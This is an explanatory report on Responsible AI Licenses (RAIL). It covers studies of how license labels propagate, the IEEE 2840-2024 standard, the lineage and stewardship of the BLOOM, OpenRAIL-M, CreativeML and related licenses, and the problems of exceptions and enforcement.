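McDuff and colleagues propose technical and social tools. Model fingerprinting puts a hidden signature into a model so that its owner can recognize a copy. Watermarking puts a detectable pattern into a model's output, which could connect a batch of fake news articles to the model that generated them. Members of the public could report violations on a forum, much as programmers discuss licensing problems on Open Source Stack Exchange. Standard wording and file formats would make the licenses easier to search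 for. The researchers expect that, without such tools, some developers may deliberately make their models bad at forbidden tasks.

Watermarks and fingerprints would help most against misuse that happens in public. They would help much less if an insurer ran a model on its own computers to set premiums, because outsiders would never see the output. A forum where employees could report misuse looks more promising for such cases. RAIL put a public place for reporting misuse on the advocacy group's list in January 2023, and its members were still proposing one two years later.

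Researchers outside RAIL have measured whether the license label reaches the next user at all. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on GitHub. When a model had an AI-specific license such as OpenRAIL or Meta's Llama license, the application kept that kind of license only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has an OpenRAIL license, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a declared license had dropped that label.

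These figures don't show that 96% of developers broke the license, because Jewitt and colleagues tracked labels and did not read the full license texts. An application's label often covers only its own code, and a program that only calls StarCoder may not contain any part of the model. The restrictions could also appear elsewhere in the application's terms. Still, someone who downloads one of those 314 applications can't learn from its label that some uses are prohibited. This weakens the hope that the licenses will build norms, since people have to see the restrictions before they can adopt them as norms.

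When the generator launched, the tooling group was considering a GitHub plugin to check license compatibility and a scanner to find RAIL licenses in code. RAIL's blog has announced neither, but university researchers have built similar tools. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. They also built a prototype that encodes almost 200 license clauses as rules and, by their measure, can resolve 86.4% of the license conflicts in applications.

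Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, used language models for the same task. Their tool, LiAgent, reads each license and marks every term as something users can, cannot or must do. It then flags conflicts, such as when a product's license permits something the underlying model's license forbids. The team reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licenses, including a version of OpenRAIL.

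Wang and colleagues found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains they studied, but that figure probably overstates the legal risk. It includes combinations of the MIT and Apache licenses, which developers routinely mix and lawyers generally regard as compatible.

### The IEEE standard

RAIL's idea has also gone through a much more formal process at IEEE, a large association of engineers that publishes technical standards. The resulting standard, IEEE 2840-2024, covers responsible AI licensing. RAIL's team had discussed standardizing its licenses at the Geneva summit in 2019. The AI Standards Hub's entry for IEEE's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) dates the project's start to 5 September 2019. The RAIL Initiative lists the working group's creation under January 2020, presumably when it began to meet. The Hub gives 12 November 2024 as the publication date, but a catalog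 entry for the finished document gives 2 May 2025. The earlier date is probably when IEEE approved the standard, which would explain the "2024" in the name.

The standard is 19 pages long and tells people how to build a license, without supplying one to copy. In its summary, IEEE (2025) sets out what a compliant license needs:

- It must state whether it covers an application, a model, source code or a combination.
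- It must include certain required clauses about use, and the licensor may add others.
- It must follow the standard's rules on how the licensor defines derivative works.

IEEE also recommends, but doesn't require, putting "RAIL" in the license's name, with the letters A, M and S in that order. The project's original scope ruled out requiring any specific legal text. The required clauses therefore presumably specify what a license must address and leave the wording to the licensor, whereas the generator supplies the exact words.

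The naming advice closely matches the scheme that RAIL published in August 2022 but leaves out D for data. When RAIL launched the generator, it was still working out suitable legal language for datasets.

An IEEE working group has far less freedom than one of RAIL's. Under the procedures for IEEE's AI standards committee (IEEE, 2021), a working group needs higher approval to start a new project or send a draft to a vote. The IEEE P1076 Working Group's *Operating Procedures* give examples of other rules. That group, which works on a language for designing computer chips, must have a chair and a secretary, and should balance different interests so that no single one dominates. It normally has 48 months to finish. The licensing standard took about 62 months from the project's start to November 2024.

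When a draft is ready, a separate group of people who signed up for the ballot votes on it. Under IEEE's general rules, at least 75% of them must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Voters can attach comments, and the working group must respond to them. IEEE's standards board then makes the final decision. RAIL's tooling group could release its generator 14 months after the call because it didn't have to go through this process. But someone who objects to a compulsory clause in the generator can only send feedback, whereas an objector in an IEEE ballot is entitled to a response.

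No public roster of the licensing working group has turned up, so it's unclear which RAIL members took part. IEEE usually lists participants in a standard's opening pages, but this standard is behind a paywall. The early talk in Geneva, the shared naming scheme and the entry in RAIL's timeline make it very likely that some members were involved, but they don't show that RAIL controlled the result.

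### Activity since 2024

The last post on RAIL's news page is from October 2022, well before the last one on its blog, but RAIL's members kept working after both. Three of them co-wrote the 2025 paper, using data from May 2025. The generator was still running on 31 October 2025, when it produced the ccBT license. The Git hash on that license identifies a version of the code but not its date, so it doesn't show when anyone last worked on the software.

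RAIL's idle website is weak evidence that its volunteers have stopped, because they coordinate on Slack and publish through conferences. But there is less evidence of activity by the working groups than by individual members. RAIL's blog has no report from any quarterly meeting, and the 2025 paper doesn't list a working group among its authors' affiliations. The tooling group may well now be a few people who maintain the generator and write papers together. There is little sign that the legal and advocacy groups ever operated as separate teams.

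## Who drafts a RAIL license and who controls its text

RAIL's volunteers control the text of only a few of the licenses that use the RAIL name. Different people usually fill the four roles involved. A drafter writes the license. A license steward controls the official text and decides whether to revise it. A licensor releases a model under the license and can enforce the terms or grant exceptions. The RAIL Initiative maintains the naming scheme, which defines what counts as a RAIL or OpenRAIL license.

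BigScience's participants drafted most of the Stable Diffusion license, and Stability AI and a university research group are its stewards. If a hobbyist fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw cartoons and shares the result, the hobbyist becomes the licensor of that version. RAIL supplied the word "OpenRAIL" in the license's title.

### Who governs each license

The RAIL Initiative's FAQ lists who governs each of eight licenses. It lists the Initiative for only two, RAIL-A and OpenRAIL-S, which correspond to the licenses that Hines wrote in 2019. BigScience governs the BLOOM license and its general successor, OpenRAIL-M. Stability AI and CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, govern CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. BigCode, the collaboration behind StarCoder, has its own license. SIL International, a Christian nonprofit that studies minority languages, also has one, because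 it wanted to release language models without exposing indigenous communities to harm. The machine learning YouTuber Yannic Kilcher governs the remaining license as an individual.

The licenses outside RAIL's control are also the popular ones. Of the 77,022 models counted with an OpenRAIL-family label in June 2025, 28,613 were under CreativeML, 6,239 under Kilcher's OpenRAIL++-M and about 4,900 under the BigScience and BigCode licenses. The developers of the other 37,240 gave only the family name, so a user can't tell from the label which text applies or who its steward is. Stability AI regards CreativeML as its own, and called it "our ethical use license" in a document for a US congressional hearing in May 2023 (Stability AI, 2023).

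The naming scheme gives RAIL little power over any of these bodies. Contractor, Muñoz Ferrandis, Lee and McDuff wrote it, according to the RAIL Initiative's blog, and they offered it as a suggestion. Their post describes no process for approving a license and no penalty for misusing the name. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, reviews licenses before adding them to its approved list. A license can meet RAIL's definition even if its drafters have never heard of RAIL. Contractor and Muñoz Ferrandis have pointed out that Meta's research-only licenses for two of its models could count as RAIL licenses.

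Outsiders often miss these distinctions. In April 2026, Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* called RAIL's volunteers "the license's steering committee", which wrongly implies that there is one license run by one committee.

### From BLOOM to OpenRAIL++-M

*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) reports that BigScience members discussed a non-commercial license for BLOOM before they considered a RAIL license. They dropped the idea because they struggled to define commercial use, and because the profit motive often affected the risk of harm less than other features of a use did. For example, a free chatbot can harass people, while a paid translation service may be harmless.

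BigScience decided to forbid particular uses instead. It drew the list from the model card (a document describing what a model is for and where it fails), participants' opinions, scientific evidence and proposed laws such as the EU AI Act. One clause, which forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort someone's behavior harmfully, follows Article 5 of the Act's 2021 draft almost word for word. In places the license is stricter than the draft. It forbids many uses in policing, asylum and the courts that the draft classed as high-risk but allowed under safeguards.

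The license that BigScience (2022) issued for BLOOM is dated 19 May 2022 and has thirteen restrictions, lettered (a) to (m). The RAIL Initiative says it "co-developed" this license, but according to its FAQ, BigScience's own working groups on legal and ethical questions and on model governance made the decisions about the text. RAIL's members therefore helped draft the license, but RAIL did not become its steward.

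The BLOOM license covered only BLOOM. The general version, OpenRAIL-M, is dated 18 August (BigScience, 2022), the day RAIL published its naming scheme. Contractor and Muñoz Ferrandis presented it eight days later in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* and acknowledged Lee's help with the license. They described the changes as minor, and most are, but one is substantive. OpenRAIL-M allows impersonating a person who consents, which the BLOOM license forbids. A film studio could therefore use a model under OpenRAIL-M to imitate an actor who had agreed to it.

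CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M*, the license for Stable Diffusion, followed on 22 August 2022. Its copyright notice names Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, two of the model's creators. The license omits two of OpenRAIL-M's restrictions: clause (e), which requires people to disclose that content is machine-generated, and clause (g), on impersonation. RAIL's FAQ mentions both deletions but doesn't give a reason or say who proposed them.

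Artists would probably have found it impractical to label every image, which may explain the first deletion. The second is more surprising, because RAIL's founders had named deepfakes as one of the misuses they wanted to stop, and an image generator is an obvious tool for making them. CreativeML still forbids defamation, harassment and spreading verifiably false content to harm others, so it covers the most malicious deepfakes. But it doesn't clearly forbid making a realistic, harmless picture of a stranger without asking them.

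The rule about passing on restrictions didn't prevent these deletions, because it applies to models, not license texts. Stable Diffusion isn't derived from BLOOM, so its creators could copy BigScience's license and remove whatever they liked. BigScience also didn't include a notice forbidding changes to the license text, like the one that opens the GPL.

RAIL's pages give conflicting accounts of which license CreativeML was adapted from. Contractor and Muñoz Ferrandis wrote in August 2022 that its drafters had adapted the BLOOM license, and Muñoz Ferrandis repeated this in his 2023 column. The FAQ calls it an update of OpenRAIL-M. The wording supports the FAQ, because CreativeML grants patent rights "where and as applicable" and gives an image generator as an example of an application, and both details appear in OpenRAIL-M but not in the BLOOM license. CreativeML therefore descends from the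 BLOOM license through OpenRAIL-M, or at least through a draft of it, since OpenRAIL-M and CreativeML are dated only four days apart.

The next change concerned clause 7, which let the licensor update a model remotely and required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". According to RAIL's FAQ, BigScience's drafters intended the clause for critical failures, when everyone would need to switch to a repaired model. Some users feared having to pay for every upgrade, even to a worse model. An essay on the website of Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, called clause 7 in some ways the most radical in the license, because it gives an outsider control over a company's running systems.

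The essay has no byline, but Luis Villa, the lawyer from the Open Source Initiative's 2022 panel, almost certainly wrote it. Its author mentions having written in 2021 about what makes a license successful, which matches Villa's post *So you want to write a successful license*. Villa wrote that post for Tidelift, which Sonar has since bought.

Kilcher proposed a fix in a video that Class Central lists as *The New AI Model Licenses Have a Legal Loophole*. Clause 7 of the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, dated 24 November 2022, is a single sentence that keeps only the licensor's right to restrict uses that violate the license. RAIL's FAQ describes OpenRAIL++-M as a template with no restrictions of its own, yet this text contains all eleven restrictions from CreativeML. Probably, Kilcher proposed a blank form and Stability AI filled it in for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released that month.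 If so, the FAQ names the template's steward but not the steward of the version most people use.

BigCode also started from OpenRAIL-M and dropped the duty to update. In its interim license, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, it added a ban on generating malware and kept the disclosure rule that Stable Diffusion's creators had deleted. It explained that a company selling a coding assistant should tell customers that a model writes the code.

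| License | Date of text | Steward named in RAIL's FAQ | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM RAIL 1.0 | 19 May 2022 | BigScience | First in the series |
| OpenRAIL-M | 18 August 2022 | BigScience | Covers any model; allows impersonation with consent |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | 22 August 2022 | Stability AI and CompVis | Drops the clauses on disclosure and impersonation |
| OpenRAIL++-M | 24 November 2022 | Yannic Kilcher | Drops the duty to use the latest model |
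| CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1 | Interim text, before March 2023 | BigCode | Adds a ban on malware; drops the duty to update |

Villa expected the licenses to need revision as technology and regulation changed, and thought this made their governance more important than that of older open licenses. But a steward has little power over models already public. None of the four dated texts in the table has a clause that moves a model to a newer version of its license. If BigScience rewrote OpenRAIL-M, a model released under the 2022 text would stay under that text until its licensor changed the license.

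### The licenses RAIL issues itself

RAIL has the most control over the AI Pubs licenses of March 2023, which its team drafted and issued. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* offers researchers four texts: an open license and a research-only license for models, and the same pair for source code. RAIL wanted to standardize the wording of such licenses and make them easier to enforce. In one place, it confusingly describes the AI Pubs licenses as designed for research use only, although two of the four are OpenRAIL licenses, which allow commercial use by definition.

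AAAI, which had hosted RAIL's symposium in 2020, told its authors about the licenses the following month. AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023) presented them as optional for releasing code and models from accepted papers and referred questions to RAIL. The announcement gave RAIL access to the researchers it had wanted to reach since 2019. AAAI had no role in drafting or enforcing the licenses, and each author who chose one became the licensor.

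RAIL no longer controls a license's text once a researcher downloads the file. On its licenses page, the RAIL Initiative describes its texts as samples that people can adapt, though it advises them to consult a legal expert before changing the restrictions. The page also offers BigScience's OpenRAIL-M as a sample, so RAIL isn't necessarily the steward of every license on its website.

### Asking for an exception

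Linguistic steganography is hiding a secret message in ordinary-looking text. Researchers use language models to find natural variations of a text, then hide the message in the choice among them. The technique might one day help people evade censors, but only if the censors don't suspect the text. The disclosure rule in clause (e) of the BLOOM license is therefore a problem for this work.

A researcher posting as murawaki raised the problem in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, and warned that the clause could threaten the whole field if many model licenses included it. The conflict is real, though perhaps not fatal. A published experiment can label its examples as machine-generated, and now that so much ordinary text comes from machines, a label wouldn't necessarily reveal a hidden message, but it would still attract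 the attention that steganographers try to avoid.

RAIL cannot grant the researcher permission. It tells people whose use is forbidden but harmless to ask the licensor for a separate license for that use. This is simple enough when the licensor is a single company, but BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration of about a thousand people. Jernite and colleagues wrote that the collaboration was already winding down in June 2022. The license names no person or office that can approve an exception on the participants' behalf.

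Only BigScience can waive clause (e). A company that has fine-tuned BLOOM can't waive it for its own users, because it has to pass the clause on to them.

In the feedback thread, a BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the comment with others in the project. The thread records no decision, and in May 2024 BigScience's license page still showed the text of 19 May 2022.

OpenRAIL-M has a different clause (e), but BigScience can't have written it in response to the researcher, who cited a paper from November 2022, three months after the new wording. The new clause covers people who generate content "and place" it in some context without a disclaimer. That arguably permits private laboratory experiments, though not a dissident's disguised post. BLOOM remains under the old clause, so the researcher's easiest solution is to use another model, such as one under an Apache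 license.

### Who chooses the restrictions

Critics have asked why a model's creators should decide which uses are acceptable. BigCode answered in its FAQ that people who build a model should do what they can to prevent harm from it. BigScience wrote in the BLOOM license that it did not aim to impose its values on users. That statement is hard to reconcile with the license's thirteen binding prohibitions, some of which are very broad. The last forbids generating information for use in asylum processes. BigScience's examples suggest that its drafters were thinking of officials who profile applicants, but the wording could also cover a charity that uses the model to help a refugee write an application.

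RAIL replies that the licensor chooses the restrictions, based on what the model can and can't do, and that no list will cover every harmful use. Muñoz Ferrandis adds that the aim is "not to standardize values". This is a good answer for an organization that trains its own model, since it can write its own list or choose an Apache license. But the many developers who fine-tune Stable Diffusion are licensors too, and they inherit eleven restrictions and can only add to them, so the answer is a poor one for them.

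Governments may strengthen the position of whoever writes the lists of restricted uses. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government center that works on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licenses do not allow "unethical usage". That leaves licensors and stewards to decide which uses are unethical. The Free Software Foundation objects to RAIL licenses altogether, and in April 2026 its licensing manager called them both nonfree and unethical.

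Each community can write its own restrictions because they are in an appendix. Villa asked whether each appendix creates a different license and whether people could combine models that carry different licenses. They usually can, because the appendices list prohibitions and a user can obey two lists at once. For example, a company that uses BLOOM to write advertisements and Stable Diffusion to illustrate them has to label the text but not the pictures. Its lawyers have to read both lists and track which applies to what. A conflict arises when one license allows only research and the company wants to sell the product.

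The standard clauses that McDuff and colleagues later proposed, and that the License Generator now supplies, would reduce this reading. They do less to address another of Villa's objections, that a one-page list can't define its terms well. Criminal and product liability laws run to hundreds of pages, and courts have written thousands more interpreting them. Even when two licenses forbid "medical advice" in identical words, a developer still has to guess whether a fitness app's suggestion to rest a sore knee counts.

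At an Open Source Initiative webinar, Villa, McDuff, Contractor and Lee discussed what to call RAIL licenses. The summary in the initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* mentions "responsible source" as an alternative to broadening the term "open source" to cover them. A new name would make it clearer that the licenses restrict use, but users would still have to find out whose restrictions they had accepted.

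### Who can enforce them

OpenRAIL-M is also unclear about who can enforce it. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licenses, gives an example in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the company's version to harass Mitchell online. The license requires the company to include the restrictions in its own terms as an "enforceable provision". Mitchell couldn't tell from the text whether BigScience or the victim could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to.

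Contractor and Muñoz Ferrandis wrote in an August 2022 post that enforcement is at the licensor's discretion. The post shows what they intended, but it isn't part of the license, and a court would start with the license's own words. The post also doesn't settle whether someone harmed by a prohibited use can sue.

Mitchell describes a stronger license that would require developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the people whose work they built on, and would let victims sue. Compulsory enforcement would probably drive away volunteers, who don't want to police strangers or pay for lawsuits. Letting victims sue is more promising, because they have a reason to sue and a licensor often doesn't. RAIL can't add that right to OpenRAIL-M, which BigScience governs, but it could add it to the AI Pubs licenses.
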